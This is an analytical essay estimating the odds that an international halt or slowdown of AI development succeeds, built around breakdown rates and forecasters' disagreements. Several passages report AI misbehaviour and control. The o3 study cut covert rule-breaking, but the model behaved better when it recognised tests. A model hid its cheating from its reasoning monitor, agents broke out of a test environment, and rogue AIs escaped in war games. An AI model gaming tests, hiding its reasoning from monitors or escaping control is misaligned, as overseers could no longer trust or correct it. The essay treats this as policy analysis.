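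The formula assumes that the two rates are constant and independent, that people recognise a solution and use it, and that a breakdown makes all the work worthless. A constant r is unrealistic because research builds on earlier research. The next table compares a constant r with two alternatives. In one, the work consists of four stages that each take a quarter of the total on average. In the other, the work takes exactly the average time.

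| Average years to a solution | Constant r | Four stages | Exactly the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 65% | 64% |
| 10 | 53% | 44% | 41% |
| 30 | 27% | 13% | 7% |

A constant r overstates the chance that a long research programme finishes in time, because it always leaves a chance of early success. But uncertainty about the difficulty makes finishing first more likely than the average time alone would suggest. Suppose the average time needed to solve alignment is equally likely to be 5 years or 50. The chance of finishing first is then 44%, the average of 69% and 18%, while putting the average time of 27.5 years into the formula gives only 29%.

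People could also convince themselves that a flawed solution works. If they make this mistake at a rate of f per year and then build superintelligence, the chance of success falls to r / (r + h + f). With r at 0.1 and h at 0.09, an f of 0.05 lowers the chance from 53% to 42%.

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with a critic that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to require it and easy enough to finish before the deal breaks down. The same formula shows how wide that range of difficulty is if we assume that superintelligence would arrive after two years on average without a halt, and that research would go equally fast with or without one.

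| Average years to a solution | Solved in time with a halt | Solved in time without one | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 80% | 16 |
| 5 | 69% | 29% | 40 |
| 10 | 53% | 17% | 36 |
| 30 | 27% | 6% | 21 |
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 8 |

A halt helps most if alignment takes about five years to solve, but it still helps a good deal if alignment takes thirty. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard can consistently believe that a halt will probably fail and that it would make success several times as likely.

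### Research by people and research by AIs

Kokotajlo expects the work to take more than a year, partly because delays add up. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says AI methods may change several times on the way to superintelligence, and developers might have to stop each time to reassess and redo some training with a different design. Safety can also slow development directly, for instance if a safer method needs a longer training run.

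He thinks a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. But if developers had a billion AIs that were as good as human researchers, thought 100 times as fast and were genuinely trying to help, he thinks they could plausibly finish in a few years. He expects Plan A to succeed if governments carry it out very well, but still puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15%.

The summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* divides the work into stages. Developers first build strong controls, in which independently trained AIs monitor one another and teams constantly attack the defences. Next, they use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to stay so in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs then do alignment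 research and finally develop systems that people can understand much better or even prove safe.

Plan A takes about five years to reach expert-level AI. With h at 0.09, the deal has a 64% chance of lasting that long. If the AIs then need three years on average to find a solution, they have a 79% chance of finishing before the deal breaks down, so the whole route has about a 50% chance of working. This leaves out the chance that people find a solution earlier and the chance that the AIs themselves cause a disaster.

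The three-year figure depends on how much of the work AIs can speed up. A billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would do the equivalent of 100 billion years of human thinking each year, but some of the work may still have to happen at human speed. If people had to do a fifth of a thirty-year research programme themselves, it would take at least six years however fast the AIs were, and at least fifteen if people had to do half.

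One critic of Plan A expects checking research to be the bottleneck. Checking is often easier than doing the research, but it still takes skilled people a lot of time, and AIs already make hard-to-spot mistakes in mathematical proofs. Better AIs might hide their errors better. Experts also disagree about which alignment research is any good, so they can't give the AIs a clear signal to learn from. A member of the AI Futures Project concedes that it may also be very difficult to make AIs competent at philosophy, which they would need to help decide what values a superintelligence should have.

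Other critics expect the AIs to be too dangerous to use. Mitchell Porter, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, argues that whatever the rules, people would lose control of millions of AIs as capable as the best human minds. To prevent this, Plan A would keep the AIs in guarded data centres. *Introducing Plan A* describes centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and with guards who would search everyone entering or leaving.

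Those safeguards make theft of the weights much harder, but the AIs would also have jobs throughout the economy, where they could do harm without escaping. The companies would have to get the controls right for years. If twenty companies each had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure per year, the chance of at least one failure in five years would be 63%. Most failures might be survivable, especially if other companies' AIs noticed them. Plan A would also pay AIs for cooperating if they turned out to be misaligned, but *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their word. In the scenario, lie detectors for AIs don't become reliable until 2037.

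The AI Futures Project replies that governments can adjust the plan. If controls won't work on expert-level AIs, the pause should begin at a lower capability level, and if alignment takes longer than expected, the pause should last longer. These changes make the plan safer but slower. AIs weak enough to control may not be good enough to speed up the research much, and a longer pause gives the deal more time to break down.

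### Plan A and Plan S as uses of the time

The AI Futures Project's preferred version of Plan S halts capability work for at least three to five years, then lets it resume much more slowly than under Plan A. Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because either deal could end early, and under Plan A improved AIs would already have done useful safety research by then. The simple formula leaves out this advantage because it counts every breakdown as a total loss.

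The choice between Plan A and Plan S also depends on c, the yearly chance that AIs allowed under Plan A cause a catastrophe. Plan A succeeds with probability r / (r + h + c) and Plan S with probability r / (r + h), where each plan has its own r and h. Plan A is the better choice if it speeds up research by a larger factor than it raises the total yearly danger, which is h + c under Plan A and h under Plan S.

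The table compares two views of Plan A with a Plan S that would need 30 years on average. All the figures except Lifland's breakdown rate are invented.

| | Speed of research compared with Plan S | Breakdown rate | Yearly chance of catastrophe from permitted AIs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S | 1x | 0.09 | 0 | 27% |
| Plan A, according to a supporter | 4x | 0.09 | 0.03 | 53% |
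| Plan A, according to a critic | 1.2x | 0.09 | 0.10 | 17% |

The supporter and the critic disagree about AIs rather than diplomacy. The critic might think, as one opponent of Plan A does, that the things AIs are good at aren't what holds alignment research back. If that's right, even a small risk from expert-level AIs isn't worth taking.

Their disagreement about the breakdown rate could matter as much. If Plan S had an h of only 0.03, it would succeed 53% of the time, as often as the supporter's Plan A. Lifland accepts that if the risk of breakdown were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better. But he guesses that Plan S is more likely to break down. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the project estimates that under Plan A there is about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected by 2040, and about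 a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or degrades badly by then.

Officials also have a harder job under Plan A, because they have to keep deciding which AIs are safe enough while companies and voters benefit from each approval. Under Plan S they can refuse all new training until there is a very strong consensus in favour of it. Lifland agrees that a fatal misjudgement is more likely under Plan A. One commenter prefers a middle course, in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve slowly, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

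Some opponents would reject Plan A even if it worked on schedule. *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* quotes a critic who calls handing over to AI in barely more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". Another critic worries that humanity would survive but permanently lose control of almost all of the future. For people who count that as failure, r is lower, because success requires more than keeping superintelligence from killing everyone.

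### Enhancing human intelligence

Some advocates of a halt lasting several decades would use it mainly to make people more intelligent. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one of them says alignment could be further beyond present researchers than landing on the Moon was beyond the ancient Greeks. On this view, another decade would help those researchers little, and using AIs that nobody knows how to align would be dangerous. More intelligent people might solve the problem, or at least find better ways to postpone superintelligence.

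The most promising method is germline engineering, which means choosing or changing an embryo's genes. One researcher who works on enhancement thinks it will quite likely work within the next couple of decades. Another advocate thinks it could very likely raise intelligence by two standard deviations in the first generation, and fairly likely by three to six. Only about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average. The main uncertainty is whether the benefits of many helpful genes keep adding up or diminish.

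The children would also need time to grow up. If the technique took 10 to 20 years to develop and the children became researchers at 20 to 25, the first of them would start work 30 to 45 years into the halt. At Lifland's breakdown rate, an agreement has only a 2–7% chance of lasting that long. It would have an even chance of lasting 40 years if h were about 0.017.

Enhancing adults would be much quicker if it worked. The researcher who is hopeful about germline engineering co-wrote a post arguing that gene editing could significantly raise adult intelligence, but now calls the post very overoptimistic. Scientists would first need breakthroughs in editing genes and in delivering the changes to the brain. Another advocate points out that adult brains have already lost many long-range connections and fixed others in place, so changing the genes may come too late. This advocate also considers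 most ideas for connecting brains to computers too speculative to rely on.

Kokotajlo thinks it almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations in less than 30 years, and very unlikely even in 60. Most people would first have to stop finding the idea abhorrent, and he expects that to happen only after the first enhanced children have grown up. He is also unsure whether more intelligent people would be more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ many very intelligent people, and enhanced ones might reach superintelligence faster. He also imagines a million people trying to build superintelligence in their basements while using brain implants that drive them slightly insane.

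His objection about speed is convincing against enhancing everyone, but a few thousand exceptional researchers might be enough to solve alignment. They could start work once they grew up, without waiting for world opinion to change. The evidence about AI companies is weaker, because it may reflect whom the companies hire rather than what intelligent people generally conclude. However, a few thousand researchers could do little to stop everyone else from racing, so enhancement on this scale would still depend on the agreement.

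Some supporters of a long halt would make a breakdown less urgent by dismantling the chip industry. Suppose countries would then need 15 years to rebuild it and train dangerous AI. If alignment research continued at the same pace during those years, the chance that the solution comes too late would be

P(too late) = exp(−15r) × h / (r + h)

With a 30-year average and h at 0.09, this is 44%, so the chance of success is 56% instead of 27%. The gain is large because the rebuilding period gives researchers time even after diplomacy fails. Governments might also use that period to revive the agreement. However, the calculation leaves out secret projects that keep their chips and the question of whether governments would agree to destroy such a valuable industry.

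### Better institutions and tools

A halt could help even if researchers made little progress on alignment. Kokotajlo lists better public debate, open-source lie detectors and ways to monitor computers without exposing private data as possible benefits. He also expects the burden of proof to shift to companies wanting to build superintelligence, which would have to show that it was safe. This would mainly reduce f, the rate at which people mistakenly believe they have a solution, and a long halt could strengthen the habit of caution.

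Reliable lie detectors for people would make agreements harder to cheat on, because leaders and researchers who refused to take the test would look suspicious. If such a tool arrived in the fifth year and halved the yearly breakdown rate from 0.09 to 0.045, the chance of finding a solution in time would rise from 27% to 35%, assuming a solution takes 30 years on average.

A member of the AI Futures Project thinks lie detectors of this kind are about two-thirds likely if the world pauses at expert-level AI. That is an argument for Plan A, since under a strict halt researchers would have to develop the detectors without expert-level AI. But other improvements don't need better AI. Community Notes, a system that lets users of a social network add context to misleading posts, started without language models, and one supporter of Plan S thinks the main obstacle to better public debate is that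 few people have tried to design for it.

An advocate of dismantling the chip industry goes further and hopes for a century of general progress. He would feel much better about restarting AI development if the great powers of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do now. His example of such progress is Europe since 1926, but that century included the Second World War. An agreement would also need h below 0.007 to have an even chance of lasting a hundred years.

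*Introducing Plan A* argues that the longer people delay, the less they gain from further alignment work and the more they risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that safe AI might prevent. Eventually, waiting becomes more dangerous than resuming AI development. Alexander expects this to happen within decades rather than centuries, and Lifland would aim to build superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years even if the deal seemed very stable.

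### How a halt could waste time

Rules that stop dangerous AI research can also slow safety research. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes provisions meant to limit this slowdown. Small training runs would need no permission. For larger runs below the cap, researchers would report their plans to an international agency, which could extend its 30-day review indefinitely. The agency's council could permit runs above the cap by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as safety evaluations.

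The draft also lets members fund alignment and interpretability research, but only through voluntary contributions. This is a weakness because the treaty's success depends on that research. AI companies now employ many safety researchers, and a halt would leave the companies with less money and less reason to pay them. Unless governments replaced the funding, r could fall just as the halt began.

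How much researchers would miss larger models depends on what they study. One critic of a halt says it is hard to prepare for a model ten times as large without seeing what it can do, and expects more from careful experiments on new models. A supporter replies that compute is basically useless for the theoretical work he values, such as that of MIRI and Steven Byrnes, and will probably remain so for decades. A strict halt would deprive researchers who experiment on new models of their most informative experiments, but it would barely hinder the theorists and would give them more time.

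A hurried restart could also undo some of the gains. During a long halt, academics and companies might accumulate unpublished methods, and chip designers might keep improving their products. If the restrictions ended suddenly, developers could use all of it at once, and safety measures tested on old models would have to work on much more capable ones. One commenter would therefore ban research on more efficient chips as well as on AI.

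The chips that accumulate under Plan A would make such a restart faster still. Forethought calculated that in 2040 a year's progress could fit into a day. A commenter on its essay doubts this, because AIs would have to get around nearly every bottleneck immediately, with no time to test their ideas against reality. But even a much smaller speed-up would be dangerous if it left people with weeks instead of a year to notice that a solution didn't work.

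### What recent research suggests about r

Nobody can measure r, because nobody knows how much of the problem remains. Experiments can show whether researchers are getting better at finding and fixing the failures they know about.

In March 2025, Anthropic described training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The result is encouraging for auditors who have full access, as inspectors might under Plan A. But Anthropic had planted the goal, and a future AI whose goals arose by accident might hide them much better.

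Other results are harder to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a training method that cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The real improvement may be smaller, because the model also became better at recognising tests, and recognising a test made it behave better. Earlier that year, OpenAI had found that a second AI could read a model's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When OpenAI penalised thoughts about cheating, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. This supports Plan A's policy of keeping reasoning readable and shows that an apparent fix can make a problem harder to see.

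In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment despite several years of work on safer training, which suggests that such research had not yet made the best systems reliable. But a company in a race may not use everything researchers know, so the incident is weaker evidence about how fast researchers could progress during a halt.

A crude alternative is to estimate from how long people have already tried. A small number of researchers have worked on alignment for about twenty years without solving it. If the present is equally likely to be any point in the time the problem takes to solve, the chance of a solution is one in three within ten more years and one in two within twenty. Averaged over all possible solution times, the chance of a solution before a breakdown is about 30% with h at 0.09. This probably understates r for a well-funded halt, because far more people work on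 alignment now than in 2006. It could also overstate r, because most current methods are for systems that people can still test and correct, and a solution for superintelligence has to work without that protection.

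## Why pessimists arrive at different totals

Alignment pessimists agree that the present course is very dangerous, but one may give a halt a several per cent chance of succeeding and another a small fraction of one per cent. Part of the gap comes from real disagreement about governments and AI. People also unknowingly answer different questions, and modest differences in their estimates for each step multiply into a large difference in the total.

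### Published figures

The most detailed public figures come from the AI Futures Project and are for Plan A, a slowdown with two pauses rather than a strict halt. The July figures below are from *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and the August ones are from Kokotajlo's interview with Lawfare.

| Whose estimate | Date (2026) | Event | Assuming | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
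| Authors of *AI 2040* | July | Plan A or something like it happens | Nothing | 5–20% |
| Kokotajlo | August | Governments adopt Plan A | Nothing | 18%, up from 15% |
| Kokotajlo | August | Companies race at full speed (Plan D) | Nothing | 20%, down from 30% |
| Kokotajlo | July | Total catastrophe | Plan A happens | About 15% |
| Kokotajlo | July | AIs turn on people | Present conditions continue | Over 50% |

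Kokotajlo earlier estimated a 15% chance that governments would adopt Plan A. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe if they do is also roughly 15%, but the two figures are unrelated.

Lawfare's interviewer, Kevin Frazier, stated the revised figures, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute them. Frazier linked the change to the attack on Hugging Face. In the same conversation, Kokotajlo called the letter from AI company employees very encouraging. The attack became public and the letter appeared within weeks of each other, so it's unclear from the figures how much each one affected his estimates.

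His chance of an unrestrained race fell by ten percentage points, but his chance of Plan A rose by only three. If his probabilities add up to 100%, the other seven points went to everything else, which now totals 62%. That includes slowing down by a few months while staying ahead of China, sabotaging Chinese projects, stopping AI work outright under Plan S, and anything he didn't list. A strict halt is part of that 62%, but neither man estimated its share.

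Multiplying the authors' 5–20% by an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the range of about 4–17%. Kokotajlo's own 18% gives about 15%. These products may be too high, because his figures are hard to reconcile with his colleagues' view of how long a deal would last. The project estimates about a 50% chance that a Plan A deal dissolves or degrades badly by 2040, and Kokotajlo thinks a race would more likely than not end with AIs turning on people. If half of all deals failed and 60% of the failures ended in catastrophe, failed deals alone would bring the risk under Plan A to 30%, twice the 15% risk that his 85% implies.

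He may be more hopeful than his colleagues about how long a deal would last, or he may think that a broken deal leaves the world much safer than no deal. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that researchers would have learned more by then and people would be better prepared, and he expects governments to destroy the new data centres. Alternatively, his 15% may apply only if governments carry Plan A through to the end. In that case it would be wrong to multiply the 85% by the chance that governments merely adopt the plan. If half of the deals hold, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and half fail, with a 60% chance, the chance of avoiding catastrophe after adoption is 62.5%. The range then falls from 4–17% to about 3–13%.

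### How modest differences multiply

Two invented forecasters show how far apart totals can get when nobody holds an extreme view. They assign these probabilities to the five steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Hopeful | Doubtful | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 36% |
| Agreement | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.51 | 17% |
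| Enforcement | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 11% |
| Duration | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 13% |
| Sufficient use of the time | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 23% |
| **Total** | **3.8%** | **0.18%** | **21** | **3.04** | **100%** |

The pessimists' estimates never differ by more than a factor of three on any step, but their totals differ by a factor of 21. An average difference of about 1.84-fold per step, multiplied over five steps, is enough to produce that gap (1.84⁵ ≈ 21).

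The logarithms divide the gap fairly among the steps. The ratio of the two totals is the product of the five ratios, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

ln(21) = ln(3) + ln(1.67) + ln(1.4) + ln(1.5) + ln(2)

Dividing each term by ln(21) gives that step's share. In percentage points, the share would depend on which forecaster changed their estimate. If the doubtful forecaster accepted the hopeful one's 0.3 for the decision, the doubtful total would rise from 0.18% to 0.54%, about a third of a point. If the hopeful forecaster accepted 0.1 instead, the hopeful total would drop from 3.8% to 1.3%, or two and a half points. On a logarithmic scale, both changes are the same size.

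These two would narrow their disagreement most by discussing whether a government will seek a halt and whether people would use the time well. If they agreed on both questions, whatever numbers they settled on, the gap between their totals would fall from 21-fold to 3.5-fold. Complete agreement on enforcement, including inspections, would still leave the totals 15-fold apart.

The gap is so large partly because the doubtful forecaster gives a lower probability at every step. If that forecaster had been the more hopeful one about enforcement and duration, by the same ratios, the totals would have differed less than fivefold. Disagreements about unrelated facts should cancel out like this at least sometimes. When they all point the same way, the two forecasters may have a single disagreement, perhaps about how governments behave when they are frightened, and have counted it five times.

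### Answers to different questions

Some remarks that sound like competing estimates are about different events. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research and a co-author of *AI 2040*, who thinks Plan A is a good plan but says governments aren't likely to adopt it. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that it would work as written if they did. Someone who agreed with both would give Plan A a lower total than either remark suggests by itself.

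Soares also thinks that Plan S "has a shot". He gives no number, and one can't be inferred, since people use the phrase for a 5% chance as readily as for a 40% chance. It's also unclear whether he means that governments might choose Plan S, that it would probably work if they did, or both. Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood, calls *AI 2040* the best summary of the possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe, but this praise for its analysis implies nothing about the odds.

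MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several paths that the world could take and concludes that all of them carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except one, in which countries build the ability to switch dangerous AI off and then halt. This is a judgement about how safe each path would be if the world took it, not an expression of confidence in a halt. Someone who accepts it completely can still think that the world will almost certainly take another path. The risks of AI takeover in Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) are also conditional on the plan. They range from 7% under his own Plan A to 75% with almost no safety effort.

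People can also disagree about whether the same outcome counts as a success. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. In one of the roughly ten that began with an informal agreement on something like Plan A, researchers aligned the AIs, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Kokotajlo counts that game as a failure, though someone who asked only whether people had avoided unsafe superintelligence would count it as a success.

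### Different views of one step

Soares and Kokotajlo disagree about the last step, using the time a halt provides. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Soares expects people who work on alignment with AIs to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He also thinks people would be unlikely to accept this and would push ahead. Kokotajlo thinks vast numbers of honest, expert-level AIs could plausibly succeed.

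Kokotajlo and Soares disagree less than this suggests. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators mistakenly approve dangerous AIs, which is nearly what Soares fears. He considers this more likely than the deal breaking down. But he expects the danger to be greatest early on, because the published research would help regulators and outside scientists learn. Soares gives a reason to doubt that more learning would be enough. If the right decision is to stop, years of cheaper goods and better medicine would make stopping less and less welcome, however much the regulators had learned.

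The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions improve at a task when every incentive favours one answer. Decisions made in the first two years of a deal might help resolve it. If regulators refused several systems that companies badly wanted to release, and those systems later turned out to be dangerous, Soares would have some reason to be more hopeful. Kokotajlo would have reason to worry if regulators approved everything, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

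Pessimists also judge the decision step differently, often because they expect different deadlines. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In *AI 2040* the international deal begins in 2029. By his estimate, then, there is about an even chance that a government following the scenario's timetable would act only after full automation had begun. According to Lawfare, Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, has a median date of 2030 for superintelligence, and Kokotajlo expects it sooner. Two pessimists could agree about how presidents respond to danger and still give different odds because one expects the president to have less time.

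The war games offer a little evidence about timing. Most began a few months before AI automated AI research. Leaders often let the situation get extreme before they reversed themselves and cooperated to shut everything down, in many cases after an incident such as an AI escaping from its data centre. Usually they were too late. In about four games, countries did shut down most data centres and began planning a slow, open restart. But when those games ran out of time, a rogue AI was hiding on stolen computers and the United States, China or both were running a secret project, so nobody found out whether the agreement would have worked.

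The players were guessing how leaders would behave, and a game that starts months before automation can't show whether governments would act years before, so four games in a hundred shouldn't be read as a 4% estimate. The games do make it more plausible that alarm can produce an agreement quickly. Many of the governments in the games did eventually decide, which suggests that a forecaster should ask when a government will decide as well as whether it will.

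Critics of Plan A's politics tend to reason from how governments act today. Kyle Corbitt, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030, least of all on the grounds that Canada would be an easy target for the United States. Kokotajlo answers this kind of objection by saying that people in Washington know very well what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after a few more years of AI. Mowshowitz similarly says that a description of the government's response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

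This reply has some force, but it can't support a particular number. It shows that the critics should be less sure, which raises the chance of both surprising hostility and surprising cooperation between the two countries. Corbitt's objection also matters less than it may seem to, because a deal could include some other way of destroying the data centres. The objection should therefore lower the estimate for a particular version of Plan A more than the estimate for "something like it".

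### Different views of how the steps depend on one another

Kokotajlo thinks the United States would be more likely to get a deal if it limited its own companies first. China would then see that the Americans were willing to make a real sacrifice, and there is plenty of American demand for regulation whatever China does. In Lawfare he contrasts this with the position of China hawks, who refuse to act domestically until they know China will do the same. A hawk might add that China has no reason to bargain for a slowdown it is already getting without giving anything up. Kokotajlo accepts that China would catch up a little, but thinks the talks could move quickly and that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

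Both sides could agree on the two probabilities that people would naturally quote, one for American regulation and one for a deal, and still disagree about whether regulation makes a deal more likely. This changes the probability that both happen. Suppose that each event has a 30% chance overall. The chance of both is 9% if they are independent, 18% if regulation raises the chance of a deal to 60%, and 4.5% if regulation lowers it to 15%.

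Richard Ngo, who helped to improve Plan A and then criticised it, raises another link between the steps. He thinks that *AI 2040* strengthens a harmful story by talking so much about a race with China. He would prefer it to deny that anyone can win such a race, since the winner would lose control of the AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but he wants to meet policymakers where they are. Mowshowitz predicts that most people would dismiss the scenario as unrealistic if it dropped the race framing. If both Ngo and Mowshowitz are right, the argument most likely to persuade Washington also makes an agreement with Beijing harder. A forecaster who assumes that whatever helps the decision in Washington also helps the agreement will then be too optimistic.

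Kokotajlo seems to think that each part of Plan A is more likely if the others happen. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that a major deal with China and making companies go much slower than they could both seem unlikely, and that total research transparency is probably the least likely. If "unlikely" means below 50% and the three were independent, the chance of getting all three would be below 12.5%, but he gives Plan A 18%. He could be counting a deal without full transparency as close enough to Plan A. The simplest explanation, though, is that he expects a government frightened enough to do one of these things to be much more willing to do the others.

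When Marius Hobbhahn, who researches scheming by AI systems, first read Plan A, he felt that too many improbable things had to go right, and so he judged the plan unrealistic. He now thinks he should have concluded that the problem is very hard and that this is the best plan available. His first feeling could have been correct about the odds, but someone committing the multiple-stage fallacy would feel the same way.

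Disagreement about dependence can also be hidden in the conditional probabilities. Suppose two people both think Washington and Beijing would agree to a halt 60% of the time after a severe disaster and 30% of the time after a milder scare. The first person sees a 10% chance that a severe disaster leads a government to seek a halt and a 20% chance that a milder scare does. This person should put the chance of agreement, once a government has decided to seek a halt, at (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.3, or 40%. The second person thinks only a severe disaster would lead a government to seek a halt and puts the chance of that decision at 10%, so this person should put the chance of agreement at 60%.

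So someone who is more doubtful about the decision can have good reason to be more hopeful about the agreement, because they think it would take a worse shock to bring about the decision. The chances of passing both steps are then 12% and 6%, so a threefold disagreement about the decision becomes a twofold disagreement about the two steps combined. The doubtful forecaster in the earlier example is lower on both steps. That could be right if they have a separate reason to distrust Beijing, or they may have overlooked how frightened everyone would be.

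### Different ideas of how long a halt has to last

MIRI's agreement might need to last for decades, while Plan A aims for about one. People who make identical predictions about treaties will therefore give different totals if one supports MIRI's agreement and the other supports Plan A. Take the hopeful forecaster's figures for every step except duration, and suppose that agreements break down at a constant rate of 5% a year:

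| Years the halt must last | Chance that it lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 3.8% |
| 25 | 29% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 14% | 0.9% |

Two people who agree about governments, inspectors and treaties can still reach totals that differ more than fourfold if one thinks the halt must last ten years and the other thinks forty. They disagree about what has to happen before the halt can end, and should discuss that. If they compared only their duration factors, 61% and 14%, they would probably start arguing about the history of arms control instead.

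For Kokotajlo and MIRI, how long a halt must last depends largely on whether AIs can help with alignment. Kokotajlo's shorter timetable relies on AIs that are honest and good at alignment work. Someone who expects those AIs to mislead people, or to do the important parts of the work badly, has to plan for a much longer halt. That doubt lowers the estimate that the time will be used well if they are judging Plan A, or the estimate that the halt will last long enough if they are judging MIRI's plan.

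In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says evidence that countries can make stable deals lasting decades would be a strong argument for something much more like Plan S. He would instead want something faster than Plan A if even a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world. Lifland's estimate of how often deals would decline supports the project's present preference, but a rate a few times lower would remove much of the case against a strict halt.

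Plan A's supporters can also cite the project's war games to argue that time alone isn't enough. In roughly two of the games that began with a Plan A deal, players put blunt restrictions on computing power and skipped the transparency. After several years they had made little progress on alignment, partly because few people could work with the AIs. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. This is weak evidence, since the project's members designed the games. But it shows how the last two steps could fail together, because a new president can more easily abandon a halt that has produced little progress.

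Byrnes doubts that a halt can gain much time by limiting large data centres, because he expects a new kind of AI to need very little computing power. He has written that he isn't sure existing efforts to delay human-level AI are helping. A forecaster who agrees with him could expect the treaty to last forty years and still give the duration step a low probability. That forecaster's answer to "how long would the agreement hold?" would be misleadingly hopeful.

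### Which steps divide them most

The pessimists quoted here disagree most clearly about how to use the time. Soares expects research with AIs to go wrong, while Kokotajlo gives an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe under Plan A, although he may be assuming that governments carry it out well. This disagreement leads to others about how long the halt must last and, as a result, whether Plan A or Plan S is better.

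They seem to disagree less about the decision and the agreement, which both Greenblatt and Kokotajlo consider unlikely, though the evidence for this is limited. The AI Futures Project's 5–20% covers both steps at once, and nobody can recover the separate factors from it. Kokotajlo's earlier 15% could be 0.3 × 0.5, which are the hopeful forecaster's figures, or 0.6 × 0.25. The main obstacle would be Washington in the first case and Beijing in the second, so anyone who wants to improve the odds would have quite different priorities. The doubtful forecaster's 0.1 × 0.3 comes to 3%, somewhat below the AI Futures Project's range, but that range is for a slowdown that allows years of further progress. An estimate of 3% for a strict halt wouldn't necessarily conflict with anything the project has said.

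The published views on enforcement come mostly from people who are optimistic about detection. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Davidson doubts whether a country would destroy its rival's data centres. He and Kokotajlo may not differ much about the odds, though, because Kokotajlo calls Davidson's alternative of freezing hardware very reasonable and says he would be very happy with it.

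A less visible disagreement, over how much computing power speeds up AI research, could matter more for enforcement. If ten times as much computing power makes research five times as fast, as Davidson assumes, a secret project with one two-hundredth of the computing power would need about 40 years to do what an open race does in one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his guess is about three times as fast, which would cut the 40 years to between 12 and 13. Inspectors with a 5% chance of finding the project each year would have an 87% chance of finding it within 40 years, but only about a 47% chance within the shorter period. Two people who agree about inspectors and governments could therefore still disagree sharply about enforcement, because they have made different, unstated assumptions about the speed of AI research.

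## What a low total implies for choosing between a halt and other routes

Working on a halt could be worthwhile even if its chance of success is only 1%. That depends on how much the chance would rise with more work, how much safer a successful halt would make the world, and whether the alternatives are any better.

### What extra effort can change

Let P be the total, R₀ the risk of catastrophe without a successful halt and R₁ the risk with one. The overall risk is

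R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₀

so the possibility of a halt lowers the overall risk by P × (R₀ − R₁). A 5% chance of cutting the risk from 95% to 25% lowers it by 3.5 percentage points. If the risk without a halt is only 40%, the same 5% chance lowers it by 0.75 points. Two people who agree about the total can therefore disagree almost fivefold about what a halt is worth.

The 3.5 points are the value of the whole chance of a halt, though, and no single group could create or destroy all of it. Advocates contribute by changing P. If their work raises one step from 0.10 to 0.12 and leaves the other steps unchanged, the total rises by a fifth, however small it was. The next table applies that increase to three invented forecasters, who all put the risk after a successful halt at 25%. The last column shows how much some other kind of work, such as safety research inside AI companies, would have to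 reduce R₀ to do as much good.

| Risk without a halt | Total before the extra work | Fall in overall risk (points) | Equivalent fall in risk without a halt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 0.18% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.16 |

So a low total counts against working on a halt, since a fifth of a small number is small. But the second forecaster should still prefer a halt if the best alternative would lower the risk by only a hundredth of a point.

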